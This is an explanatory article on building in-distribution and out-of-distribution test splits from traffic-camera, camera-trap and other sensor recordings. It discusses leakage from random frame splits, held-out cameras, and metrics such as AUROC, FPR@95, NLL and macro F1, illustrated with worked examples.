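# Splitting real camera and sensor recordings into in-distribution and out-of-distribution data

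## What is an in-distribution and out-of-distribution split of a recording?

A machine-learning model usually works best on data that resemble its training data. An in-distribution and out-of-distribution split uses existing recordings to measure how the model performs on data that differ from its training data. The test designer divides an archive into two parts recorded under different conditions, trains the model on only one part, and tests it on the other.

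Suppose engineers train a program to count vehicles using images from five street cameras, and it counts well on new images from those cameras. The city then connects it to a sixth camera, mounted at a different height over a different junction. Later, a bus stops in front of one of the original cameras and hides half the road, and then rain leaves drops on the lens. The program still returns a count for every image, even though the training images showed nothing like these conditions.

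New images of ordinary traffic from the five cameras in dry weather are in-distribution (ID) data because they come from the same conditions as the training data. Images from the sixth camera, images with the bus and images taken in rain are out-of-distribution (OOD) data because those conditions were absent from training. A designer can look for such cases in an archive beforehand. A *group* is all the images that share a condition, such as the same camera, a view-blocking bus or the same rainy afternoon. Many papers call this a "domain". *Holding out* a group means keeping all its recordings out of training so that it can serve as a test. Even a few frames from the sixth camera among the training images would weaken the test, because the model would already have learned from that junction.

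### The CityCam archive

All three situations occur in one archive of city traffic cameras. *Understanding Traffic Density from Large-Scale Web Camera Data* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the archive as WebCamT, but later work, such as the comparison of traffic datasets in *TrafficCAM*, calls it CityCam. Zhang and colleagues chose 212 web cameras at key intersections in New York. For four weeks, they downloaded four separate hours of video a day from each camera, between early morning and evening, for a total of 60 million frames. The frames are only 352 by 240 pixels and have compression artefacts. They are also one to three seconds apart, so a moving car may appear in only one of them.

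The team annotated 60,000 of these frames, or one in a thousand. They drew a box around each vehicle, labeled it as one of ten types (taxi, van, big bus and so on), and tagged each frame with the time and one of five kinds of weather. They used 45,850 frames for training and 14,150 for testing. The test videos come from different times than the training videos.

The task is to count the vehicles in an image. Finding them one by one works badly because a car at the top of the frame can be as small as 5 by 5 pixels, and cars hide one another at rush hour. Zhang and colleagues instead divide each vehicle's count of 1 evenly among the pixels in its box, so each pixel in a 25-pixel box receives a density of 1/25. Densities add where boxes overlap, and the sum over all pixels is the number of vehicles. Their best network predicts this density map, sums it, and adds a learned correction, because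 large buses and trucks close to the camera otherwise make the total inaccurate. On test videos from eight cameras, its average error was 2.74 vehicles downtown and 2.52 on parkways.

The three splits of CityCam (new cameras, buses that block the view, and a rainy afternoon) first appeared in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* (2023). *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) then described them more fully. It uses a simpler counter, which passes each image through ResNet50, a network already trained on ImageNet photographs, and only a small network on top of it learns to count. The small network gives a predicted count and a standard deviation, which estimates how far off the count may be. "In-distribution" refers to the street images used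 to train this small network, although ResNet50 was trained on a far wider range of pictures.

### Groups as a mixture

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arose in real applications, give the idea a compact form. An archive contains a number of groups. Each group d has its own distribution P_d, from which its images and their correct answers come. The training data are a mixture of these distributions, and the test data are another mixture of them:

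P_train = Σ q_train(d) · P_d

P_test = Σ q_test(d) · P_d

The sums run over all groups, and the weights q in each line add up to one. If the five training cameras contribute equally many images, each has a training weight of 1/5, and the held-out sixth camera has a training weight of zero. An ID test uses new images with the training weights, so q_test = q_train. An OOD test puts all its weight on groups whose training weight is zero. The ID-OOD gap is the difference between a model's scores on the two tests.

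Weights can also change without any of them being zero. If rain makes up 2% of the training images and half of the test images, the training data includes rain, but not much. Koh and colleagues call this a subpopulation shift. They typically judge models by performance on the worst group in this case, whereas for held-out groups they usually average the error over the test data. The distinction between the two cases is not always clear in practice. CityCam's bus split has about 17,000 training images, and if one of them contained an overlooked bus, the training weight for buses would be very small instead of zero.

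The mixture defines OOD by where an image came from. In their theoretical part, de Mathelin and colleagues define it by what the image is like. They treat the training domain as a region in the space of all possible inputs, and anything outside that region is OOD. The two definitions can give different answers for the same image. An empty road in fog looks much the same from many cameras, so a foggy image from the held-out camera is OOD by its source but perhaps not by its content. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four meanings of the term and warn that its ambiguity lets people believe in progress that holds only in limited cases. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, use an operational definition in their tests on medical and industrial images, arguing that an absolute boundary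 fixed in advance would presuppose a perfect OOD detector. Splits of recordings are also operational. The designer's rule determines which images count as OOD, so understanding a split requires examining that rule.

### A value for each recording, and a cut

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) divides that rule into two functions. A characterization function c takes a recording and returns a value, such as a camera number or a score. A splitting function f takes that value, compares it with the values of all recordings in the archive if necessary, and returns "seen" or "unseen". Training and validation use only the seen part.

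For a camera split, c(image) is the number of the camera, and f returns "unseen" for every number on a list. In CityCam, the list consists of five cameras drawn at random from ten. For a rare event, c can be a tag that is 1 if the annotators marked a big bus covering much of the view and 0 if they did not, with f(1) = "unseen". It can also be a rarity or danger score, with f as a threshold. For weather, the obvious c is the annotators' weather tag, but the CityCam split, as de Mathelin and colleagues describe it, uses the time of recording on one February day. There f returns "unseen" from 2 pm onwards, although the drops blur the lenses only after 4 pm. So c may correspond only loosely to the condition of interest.

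Navarro and colleagues apply the recipe to about 45,000 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, where the task is to predict how road users will move. One of their characterization functions counts the road users that don't affect the car's decisions, and f holds out the 15% of scenes with the most of them. Another gives each scene a safety score, and f again holds out the top 15%. The third turns the road map into a graph and then into a list of numbers; f clusters the scenes and holds out the most clearly separated clusters. In *Shifts* (2021), a benchmark that also includes vehicle motion prediction, the value of c is a pair, location and precipitation. The shifted parts differ from the training set in one or both, and sleet appears only in the final evaluation data.

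A designer can keep c and change f. De Mathelin and colleagues did so with eight ordinary tables of measurements, which have no camera numbers or weather tags. Their c was each row's position along the direction in which the rows vary most. In one split, they trained on the middle half and held out both ends, so the model had to extrapolate. In the second, they trained on the ends and held out the middle, so it had to interpolate. On average, the held-out rows were harder to recognize in the second split, although the data and c were the same.

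Much of the appeal of re-splitting is that it needs no new recordings. With street cameras, however, a different junction brings different traffic as well as a different view, so more than the induced shift varies. Navarro and colleagues argue that only the induced shift varies, because format and quality stay fixed.

### Counting on, or raising an alarm

A designer can use the held-out images to test OOD generalization, which is whether the model still counts correctly on them, or OOD detection, which is whether the model's uncertainty rises on them so that an operator can set the count aside. A test of OOD detection doesn't measure whether the count was right.

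Improving a classifier's detection of new classes can make it less accurate on altered images of the classes it knows. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier both normally and with outlier exposure. This method adds images from outside the known classes to the training data and trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on them. It improved the detection of new classes on most of their benchmarks, but reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. A network trained this way also becomes less confident on unusual images that it could have classified correctly.

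Whether a counter should cope with out-of-distribution images or flag them depends on the group. De Mathelin and colleagues reason that new cameras differ from old ones mostly in their backgrounds, so a user may reasonably expect a counter trained on five cameras to cope with a sixth. But when a bus blocks the view or the lens is full of water, people can't cope with the anomaly either, and the user wants an alarm. This argument is convincing, but it seems inconsistent with their own scoring, which treats all three splits as detection problems. A counter with a perfect detection score on the camera split would raise an alarm at every newly installed camera.

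Some researchers would not call any of these images OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) uses the term only for semantic shift, meaning classes that were absent from training. It treats familiar classes under new lighting, style or image quality (covariate shift) as ID, since the classifier ought to handle them. Counting has no classes to add, so under this rule all three CityCam splits would be ID. The rule makes sense for a new camera but fits the rain poorly, because late in the afternoon the images became so blurred that even the human annotator could no longer count the vehicles accurately.

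### The scores, on five images

Suppose a counter gives these results on three ID images and two OOD images. The numbers are invented.

| Image | Group | True count | Predicted count | Standard deviation | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ID | 10 | 11 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | ID | 14 | 12 | 2 | 1.19 |
| C | ID | 25 | 21 | 4 | 1.89 |
| D | OOD | 20 | 8 | 3 | 9.10 |
| E | OOD | 18 | 6 | 6 | 3.79 |

The standard deviation is the uncertainty score. AUROC is the chance that a random OOD image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID image. Pairing each OOD image (D and E) with each ID image (A, B and C) gives six pairs. Image E scores higher than A, B and C, while image D scores higher than A and B but lower than C. The OOD image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing would give 50% and perfect separation 100%.

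An operator, however, has to pick a threshold. FPR@95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is loose enough to catch 95% of the positives, and lower is better. Li and colleagues treat ID images as the positives. With only three ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all three, which puts the threshold at 4. Image D, with a score of 3, is then wrongly accepted as ID, while E is correctly rejected. One of the two OOD images is therefore a false positive, and FPR@95 is 50%. If OOD images are the positives instead, the threshold must drop to 3 to catch both. Image C is then wrongly flagged as OOD, so one of the three ID images is a false positive and FPR@95 is 33%. The AUROC is 83% either way. Anyone comparing FPR@95 across papers needs to check which class counts as positive.

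Neither score uses the true counts. Replace every predicted count in the table with nonsense and both stay exactly as they were. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) does depend on the counts. In the form that de Mathelin and colleagues use, which leaves out a constant, the loss for one image with true count y, predicted count μ and standard deviation σ is

NLL = ½ · [ log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ² ]

The counter is off by 12 vehicles on both D and E, but its loss is 9.10 on D and 3.79 on E because it was more confident about D. With a standard deviation of 12 on D, its loss there would have been 2.98. The fraction in the loss penalizes misplaced confidence, and the logarithm penalizes large standard deviations, so a model can't get a low loss by reporting high uncertainty on every image. The average loss is 1.19 on the ID images and 6.45 on the OOD images, an ID-OOD gap of a little over 5.

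### Unrelated datasets and artificial noise

Most work on detection takes its OOD data from another dataset. In a standard test, which *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* also runs, a network is trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and then shown house numbers (SVHN). Another test trains on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and uses handwritten digits (MNIST) as the OOD data. With this approach, nobody has to hold out part of the original dataset, and it is clear which images are in-distribution and which are OOD. But the subject of the images changes completely, and a shop that sorts pictures of clothes has little reason to expect digits. A difference that is obvious to people can also be hard for a network to detect. A deep ensemble, which is several separately trained networks whose disagreement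 adds to the uncertainty score, reached an AUROC of 90.9% on the house numbers but only 62.7% on the digits.

Artificial noise has the opposite problem. The designer blurs ID images, adds speckle or changes their colours, so that one property changes by a known amount and the rest stay the same. Koh and colleagues value such tests for clean analysis, and mention a case in which training on artificial blur helped with naturally blurry photographs, but they caution that robustness to synthetic changes may not carry over to real ones. A held-out group keeps the same task and archive but changes the conditions in a way that a counter in use will eventually meet. However, the designer can't change one property at a time, because the raindrops on a CityCam lens come with that afternoon's light and traffic.

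## Why is a random split of the frames not enough?

An ID test needs new images from the training cameras. The quickest way to get some is to shuffle all the frames from those cameras, train on 90% of them and test on the rest. But frames from one stream are not independent draws from their group's distribution, as this method requires, because the buildings and road markings stay fixed, the light changes slowly over minutes or hours, and a car waiting at a red light appears in frame after frame. At CityCam's frame rate, a queue that stands still for thirty seconds produces 10 to 30 frames with nearly the same picture and the same vehicle count.

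Shuffling scatters these near-copies over both sides of the split. Suppose each frame goes into training with probability p. A test frame has one neighbour before it and one after it, and both miss the training set with probability (1 − p)². The chance that at least one of them is in training is therefore

1 − (1 − p)²

With 90% of the frames in training, the chance that a test frame has at least one adjacent frame in training is 1 − 0.1² = 99%. With 80% it is 96%, and with 50% it is 75%. If frames two steps away also count as near-copies, the 75% rises to 94%.

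The same arithmetic fits a real collection of cattle photographs. *BoviShift* (Shagor, Tonmoy and Miah, 2026) has four photographs of almost every animal, and one of its splits randomly assigns 70% of the images to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing. By chance, about 98% of the animals in the test set should also have a photograph in the training set, and 899 of 913 did.

This is a form of leakage, where information about the test data reaches the training set. A network can do well on a leaked frame by reproducing the count from a nearly identical training frame, which won't help it count traffic on later days.

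### A higher ID score and a wider gap

Leaked neighbouring frames raise the ID score but not the OOD score, because the held-out groups have no frames in training. The gap between the two scores therefore grows by as much as the ID score is inflated.

Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, trained the same small object detector on two kinds of split, one random and one that kept visually similar images together. They scored each model on its own validation images, which serve as the ID test here, and on a separate test set. For the wheat photographs, that test set came from Asian regions that neither model had trained on. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), a measure of detection performance with a maximum of 100.

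| Images | Split | Validation | Separate test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat fields | Random | 80.0 | 61.5 | 18.5 |
| Wheat fields | Grouped | 70.0 | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| Drone video | Random | 38.0 | 29.1 | 8.9 |
| Drone video | Grouped | 30.6 | 29.2 | 1.4 |

The two models do about equally well on the separate tests. Only the validation score changed, which shrinks the gap between validation and test scores by more than half on wheat and almost eliminates it on the drone video. Grouping probably overcorrects, though. On wheat, the clusters of similar images largely coincided with geographic regions, so the grouped validation set was partly OOD. The true ID score for wheat is likely between 70 and 80.

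A random split can also distort detection scores. A counter that has memorized its ID test frames will probably have low uncertainty on them, which makes any unfamiliar image easier to detect. De Mathelin and colleagues drew CityCam's ID test frames at random, so the running example may have this problem.

### How large is the inflation?

*The Forchheim Image Database for Camera Identification in the Wild* (2020) tests whether a network can tell which of 29 devices took a photograph, with the same devices in the training and test sets. Splitting the photographs randomly gave 99.2% accuracy, while splitting each device's photographs by time gave 93.9%. For a network trained on degraded images and tested on WhatsApp-compressed ones, switching from a random split to a time split lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points.

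In other experiments it is less clear how much of the difference is due to leakage. In *The frame-level leakage trap*, Woo (2026) used frames from a rendered film to test a network that separates surface colour from lighting. The score for surface colour, in decibels (higher is better), was 17.65 with randomly chosen test frames, 17.28 when the test frames came from the later part of each scene, and 16.16 when whole scenes were held out. Woo treats the entire 1.49 decibel drop as inflation of the random-split score. But a new scene has different characters, materials and lamps, so a benchmark with a separate OOD test would count most of that drop as the effect of the shift. Only the drop from 17.65 to 17.28 compares two tests on scenes that also appear in training. That drop may grow with longer training, since earlier and longer runs on randomly split frames reached nearly 29 decibels, although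 Woo didn't run those as a controlled comparison.

Leaking even a small share of the test images into the training set can raise the score considerably. In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on Volvo driving recordings. With the training and test sequences fully separate, it reached an mAP of 0.486 (on a scale to 1). They then copied 10% of the test images into the training set, replacing an equal number of training images, and the score rose to 0.595. By a rough calculation, the score would have been about 0.54 if the detector had become perfect on the copied images and stayed the same on the others, so the rest of the gain presumably came from the other test images, which show the same roads as the leaked ones. With all test images leaked, the score was 0.835.

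Sometimes a random split barely inflates the score. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of optical brain recordings, found that shuffled trials gave only 1.3 points more accuracy than consecutive blocks on average, and 0.3 points once two tasks were left out. In the cattle study, macro F1 with the random split was higher for breed (0.500 against 0.440) but slightly lower for coat colour (0.885 against 0.896). The two tests used different animals, so neither difference is due to leakage alone. The pattern is still plausible, because a red coat is visible in any photograph and having seen that bull before adds little.

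The effect of leakage can also depend on how the test images were labeled. In *E-Waste-Bench*, Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured leakage in web photographs of computer hardware, where a random split would leave 75% of test images with a near-copy in training. Leaked near-copies raised accuracy by 3.0 points when a model had labeled the test images, but by less than 0.1 when people had. This is likely because the labeling model makes the same mistake on both copies, so a network that has learned the mistake is scored as correct when it repeats it. Something similar could happen with street cameras if an annotator overlooks the same half-hidden car in several consecutive frames.

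Most of these comparisons change the test images along with the split, which can hide the effect or exaggerate it. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) shows this with NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for driving models in which 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The paper makes a new split, in which training and test scenes come from separate places, and trains a version of each model on each split. For one camera-based model, the two versions' scores differed by 0.3 points out of 100 when each was tested on its own split's test scenes. When both were tested on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on, the version trained on the new split scored 3.8 points lower. Across the three models that use sensors, this drop ranged from 3.4 to 6.1 points, compared with 1.5 for a model without sensors, which can't recognize a place. The model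 with the largest drop lost 6.9 points on scenes where a training drive in the original split had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points on the other scenes.

### Keeping neighbours together

The basic remedy is to assign whole groups of frames, instead of single frames, to training or testing. For wildlife cameras, the natural group is the burst of frames taken each time something moves. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) describes bursts of 3 to more than 10 frames and keeps each one whole. *SatoyamaCT* (2026) merges images from the same site when the gaps between them are no longer than 120 seconds, because a lingering animal can trigger the camera again after 5 to 60 seconds. A deer that leaves for three minutes and comes back could still end up in both the training and test data. *SatoyamaCT* also defines a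 wider group, with gaps of up to 30 minutes, but uses it to count visits. Grouping deletes no images, but it leaves fewer units to distribute, and large groups make an exact 80/20 split hard to achieve.

Splitting by day is coarser and needs only a date. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), an early wildlife-camera benchmark, tests on odd days and trains on even days at the same locations, and iWildCam, a later one, also splits by day. The 2018 benchmark avoids a single cut date because vegetation and animal populations change with the seasons, which would have added a second shift to the ID test. *Breath-Dx* (2026), which screens breath for disease with an electronic nose, shows the difficulty. Its average AUROC was 0.05 to 0.12 lower on later recordings than under random splitting, but that gap mixes leakage with the slow drift of the sensor. Alternating days avoids most of this but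 leaves much less data for training: in the 2018 benchmark, the odd days took 15,827 images for testing and left 13,553 for training.

Blocks still touch at their edges, so the last frame of one may look just like the first frame of the next. Removing the frames around each boundary creates a buffer. Using brain scans of people listening to stories, *LITcoder* (2025) found that scores were highest with shuffled data, lower with continuous blocks, and lowest when the blocks' edges were also trimmed. The buffer can also be a distance. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) tests models that draw a map reaching about 30 metres ahead of and behind a car. Maps from cars up to 60 metres apart can overlap, and in one check the researchers dropped every test sample within 60 metres of a training sample.

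Timestamps are often missing, and the same picture can enter an archive twice, so the last step is to search for near-duplicates. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) examined seven popular image datasets and found that each had images shared between its training and test sets. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, could recover capture information for only 38% of 48,364 British wildlife images. For the others, he compared every pair using a network's numerical summary of each image and a 64-bit fingerprint of its light and dark areas. He linked two images if their summaries were very similar, or if their fingerprints almost matched and their summaries were at least fairly similar. He then grouped images connected by a chain of links, which gave 27,357 groups.

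Chains can link too many images into one group. Lobandi and colleagues at first grouped their photographs this way and got a single group of 76,558 products on white backgrounds, so they switched to comparing each image with one central image per group. A fixed street camera is especially prone to this problem because every frame has the same background, so a loose threshold would merge the camera's entire record. A strict threshold removes less data. Fergus found 1,039 exact copies of training images in a test collection of 21,640 that was supposed to be independent. Removing every sequence that contained a copy eliminated 1,428 images, or 6.6% of the collection.

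After all this, 16–18% of Fergus's held-out images still shared a camera view with a training image but showed different content. Whether that is leakage depends on the claim. An ID test for a counter that will stay on the same five cameras should include their backgrounds. If the claim is about new places, even a split by recording can leak. In *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability*, Kang (2026) studied recordings from farm vehicles. Each recording went wholly into training or validation, but different recordings revisited the same plots. Under that split, a near-infrared camera seemed better than a colour camera at finding the edges of rice paddies. The advantage disappeared when Kang separated the sites, so the leak had affected the comparison between the cameras.

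### How long should a block be?

A block should be much longer than the time over which a model's errors remain similar. If e(t) is the error at time t, the autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between e(t) and e(t + k) over the whole record. It is close to 1 for neighbouring frames of a standing queue and falls towards zero as the scene changes. *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026), which works with environmental sensors, separates its seven-day blocks with a 36-hour buffer, the shortest lag at which the autocorrelation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* (2025) similarly sets the width of its spatial blocks by the distance over which data remain correlated.

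Leaving a buffer of length G after each block of length B loses G / (B + G) of the record. Seven-day blocks with a 36-hour buffer lose 18%. One-day blocks would lose 60% and four-week blocks only 5%, but a year holds just a dozen four-week blocks, so the test set could easily miss a season. *fNIRSAtlas* similarly reports that blocked test sets can be unbalanced, and offers both kinds of split for that reason.

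In street traffic, errors at eight in the morning may resemble those at eight the next morning. This daily pattern is part of the training conditions, so there is no need to remove it. CityCam's separate hours of video are already convenient blocks, and keeping each hour whole discards no frames.

### How common are random splits?

Random splits remain common in research on satellite and other geographic data. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, reviewed 137 studies of floods, wildfires, droughts and other hazards, and recorded which test supported each study's main result. It was a random split in 35.0% of the studies, a held-out event in 22.6%, a held-out time in 19.7%, a held-out region in 18.2%, a spatial block in 5.1% and a held-out sensor in 1.5%. They warn that these categories overlap. The counts total 140 for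 137 studies, so adding up the held-out categories would overstate how many studies relied on a stricter test. In all, 71.5% of the studies reported an OOD experiment, though not necessarily as the main result.

Farajpoor and Narimani also defend random splits for interpolation, where a model fills in values within a well-defined set of data. They object to using a result from a random split to support a claim about a new event, place or sensor. Blocked tests can mislead in the other direction. Kang cites work by Wadoux and colleagues, who found that these tests greatly underestimate a map's accuracy within the area sampled, because they score the model only where it has no nearby data.

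A city might want counts for the many unannotated frames in the CityCam archive, which come from the same four weeks as the annotated ones. A random split is roughly the right test for this, provided that the test frames are about as far from the training frames as the unannotated frames are from the annotated ones. It is the wrong test for a counter that has to work next month, because next month's frames will have no annotated neighbours.

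## How are cameras held out?

Splitting by burst or by day keeps near-copies of training images out of the test set, but every test image still comes from a camera that is also in the training set. A city that connects a new camera needs to know how well the model works on cameras it wasn't trained on, which requires testing on held-out cameras. The difficult decisions are which cameras to hold out, how many, and from where.

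### What a fixed camera brings with it

A fixed camera films one scene for weeks or years. All its images share a background, a camera height, an angle, a lens and the way light falls on the scene. These properties affect how objects look. A car covers more pixels under a low camera than under a high one. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, some wildlife cameras use infrared light at night and others use a white flash, so the same bobcat looks quite different in their photographs.

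Each camera also has its own mix of labels, which gives a model a shortcut. Suppose a camera by a stream photographs raccoons 80% of the time and coyotes 20% of the time, while a camera on a ridge has the opposite mix. A model that ignores the animals and names the usual species for each background will be right on 80% of new photographs from these cameras. At a third camera, where both species are equally common, it will be right half the time, no better than guessing. An ID test can't expose this shortcut because it uses the training cameras, where the shortcut works. Koh and colleagues suspect that wildlife models use a similar shortcut, and that this may explain their drop in performance at new locations. A vehicle counter could likewise learn that one junction usually has about a dozen vehicles and another about three.

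### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

For the 2018 benchmark, the researchers randomly chose 20 locations from an archive of 140, each with a wildlife camera, or camera trap. They used only locations in the American Southwest so that a new location would mean a new background but not new species. The 20 locations have 57,868 images, which show 15 kinds of animal or no animal.

Ten locations were drawn at random, nine for the OOD test set (23,275 images) and one for the OOD validation set (1,725 images). The remaining ten locations supply the training images and the ID test images, which were taken on alternate days. The ID validation set is stated to be 5% of the images from the training days, but its 3,484 images are about 20% of them.

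The two validation sets have a purpose. In each experiment, the researchers saved one version of the network that did well on the ID validation images and another that did well at the OOD validation location, and each was meant for the matching test. The OOD scores therefore don't suffer from a network picked only for its performance at familiar places. These are the error rates in percent:

| Input to the classifier | Seen locations | Unseen locations | Increase in error |
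|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images, including empty ones | 20.83 | 41.08 | 97% |
| Whole images with animals | 19.06 | 41.04 | 115% |
| Cropped animals | 8.14 | 19.56 | 140% |
| Cropped animals, most confident frame of each burst | 7.06 | 15.77 | 123% |

Cropping images to the animal removes most of the background. This roughly halved the gap in error between seen and unseen locations, from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points, which suggests that the background was only part of the problem. Error at seen locations fell by a larger proportion than the gap did, so the relative increase in error at unseen locations grew. Cropped images can still differ in angle, lighting, camera type and the animal's pose. At one unseen location, the network classified a cropped bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84.

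Detecting animals generalized to new locations much better than identifying their species. One detector's mAP fell from 77.1 at seen locations to 70.2 at unseen ones, but only from 84.8 to 84.1 when it was scored on the most confident detection in each burst. A detector can treat all animals as one class, so it gains less from learning which species are common at each location.

Adding training images lowers the error rate at unseen locations, but slowly. The researchers fitted curves to the results for each class and estimated that a network needs 10,000 examples of a class to reach the same error rate at unseen locations as it does with 500 examples at seen locations. This factor of 20 is only a rough estimate, because the points scatter widely around the curves (the average r² is 0.26).

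Newer networks have not removed the gap. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained several models on the same ten locations, using crops from an automatic animal detector. Most of these models build on CLIP, a network that learned from images paired with captions. The best of them, WildCLIP, had an error rate of 8.3% at seen locations, about the same as in 2018, and 15.5% at unseen ones, down from 19.6%. The comparison with 2018 is rough, because people drew the boxes for the 2018 crops and the detector changed which images were in the test.

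Some of that gap may have nothing to do with training. Santamaria and colleagues also tested plain CLIP, without training it on any of the 20 cameras. It scored 39.1% on test images from the ten "seen" locations and 34.7% on those from the nine "unseen" ones, although all of them were equally new to it. A model trained only on African photographs scored 50.1% and 40.0%. The nine held-out locations thus seem to have harder images or a harder mix of species, which can easily happen when nine cameras are drawn at random.

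### iWildCam2020-WILDS

Koh and colleagues built a much larger test of the same kind for their WILDS collection. It has 203,029 images from 323 traps in several countries, with 182 classes. About a third of the images belong to the class "empty".

Camera traps, rather than individual images, are first divided at random into OOD validation, OOD test and a remaining group. The dates from the traps in the remaining group are then randomly assigned to training, ID validation or ID test, with all images from a burst kept in the same split.

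A trap that ran for only a few days may, by chance, have no dates in training but some in the ID test. The ID test, which should contain only cameras seen in training, would then include an unseen one. If a trap was missing from any of the three parts, the researchers therefore moved all its images into training. They also removed test images of any class that was absent from training, since the model could not have named it. Removing these images makes the test a little easier than working with a real new trap, which may well photograph a species that nobody has labeled yet.

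The table shows the resulting sizes, together with the scores of the original 2021 baseline, which is built on ResNet50.

| Part | Traps | Images | Macro F1 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 | – | – |
| ID validation | among the 243 | 7,314 | 48.8 | 82.5 |
| ID test | among the 243 | 8,154 | 47.0 | 75.7 |
| OOD validation | 32 | 14,961 | 37.4 | 62.7 |
| OOD test | 48 | 42,791 | 31.0 | 71.6 |

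The split draws whole camera traps instead of individual images, so a set's share of the traps can differ from its share of the images. The 48 OOD test traps are 15% of all traps but hold 21% of the images. Half of the 323 traps have 194 images or fewer, while the busiest has 8,494. If that trap were in the OOD test set, it would supply a fifth of the set's images.

The 32 validation traps let developers choose settings for new cameras without looking at the test cameras. Koh and colleagues got a macro F1 of 31.0 on the OOD test when they chose settings with these traps, and 29.8 when they used ID validation images. The ID score hardly changed. The benefit is small here, but a developer who tuned a model on the 48 test traps would no longer be testing it on unseen cameras.

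### Why macro F1 fell by 16 points and accuracy by 4

The baseline's macro F1, which weights every class equally, was 16.0 points lower on the OOD test than on the ID test. Its accuracy, which weights every image equally, was only 4.1 points lower.

An invented example shows how far apart they can move. A test set has 90 empty images and 10 ocelots. At the training cameras, the model labels all the empty images correctly and recognizes 8 ocelots, but calls the other 2 empty. At new cameras it still labels all the empty images correctly, but recognizes only 3 ocelots. For each class,

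F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of images correctly given that label, FP the number wrongly given it, and FN the number that should have received it but didn't.

| | F1, empty | F1, ocelot | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cameras | 98.9% | 88.9% | 93.9% | 98% |
| New cameras | 96.3% | 46.2% | 71.2% | 93% |

Accuracy falls by 5 points and macro F1 by almost 23. Koh and colleagues prefer macro F1 because rare species are often the ones conservationists most need to monitor. A model that mostly separates empty images from those with animals can stay fairly accurate at a new camera trap but be of little use for monitoring rare species.

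Accuracy also depends on how many easy images a set of traps contains. It was 62.7% on the OOD validation traps, 8.9 points lower than on the OOD test traps. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to the validation traps having a smaller share of empty images. Macro F1, however, was 6.4 points higher on the validation traps than on the test traps. A weakness of macro F1 is that it averages over the classes present in each set, so a rare species that appears at the validation traps but not at the test traps affects only the validation score.

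The two ID sets come from the same traps on different days, yet their accuracy differs by 6.8 points. The ID test and the OOD test differ by only 4.1 points, so the accuracy gap alone would be weak evidence that new cameras hurt the model. In macro F1, the two ID sets differ by only 1.8 points, while the ID-OOD gap is 16.0. The size of the ID-OOD gap still depends on which traps were drawn. It would have been 9.6 points on the 32 validation traps instead of the 48 test traps, although the researchers had also used the validation traps to select the model.

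### How much of the gap remains?

Every training image comes with its camera's number, which a training method could use to discourage camera-specific shortcuts. Koh and colleagues tried three such methods. CORAL, which pushes the network's internal features towards the same averages and correlations at every camera, raised the OOD macro F1 from 31.0 to 32.8 but lowered the ID score from 47.0 to 43.5. Group DRO, which gives more weight to the camera with the highest loss, lowered the OOD score to 23.9. IRM, which trains the network towards features that suit the same final classifier at every camera, lowered it to 15.1.

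Starting from a network with broader training has helped more. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) adapted CLIP to the wildlife images with two extra penalties. One keeps the adapted network's outputs close to those of the original CLIP on distorted copies of the training images. The other discourages the network from giving different answers to an image and its distorted copy. With a mid-sized version of CLIP, macro F1 was 51.7 at seen traps and 39.3 at unseen ones, a gap of 12.4 points. Accuracy was 81.1% at seen traps and 78.3% at unseen ones.

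The OOD score has risen by 8 points to 39.3, but it is still below the 47.0 that the 2021 baseline scored on the camera traps it was trained on. About three quarters of the 2021 gap between in-distribution and OOD scores remains, measured in points. Larger networks may score higher.

The comparison with 2021 also has problems. Yuan and colleagues describe their training set as about 201,000 images from 323 locations, but 323 is the number of traps in the whole WILDS version, including the held-out ones. Their split may differ from the official one, or the description may be wrong. Their simpler baselines are also surprisingly weak. Ordinary fine-tuning of a CLIP ResNet50 gave them an ID macro F1 of 23.1, less than half what Koh and colleagues got with a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Their method's gain over ordinary fine-tuning may therefore look larger than it would against a well-tuned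 baseline.

Before any adaptation, all three versions of CLIP they tried were more accurate on the OOD test than on the ID test, for instance 15.2% against 10.6% for the mid-sized one. So the held-out traps were not harder for a network that had trained on neither set, whereas the nine held-out locations in the Southwest were. Scores this low are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the gap appearing during training, as the network adjusts to particular traps.

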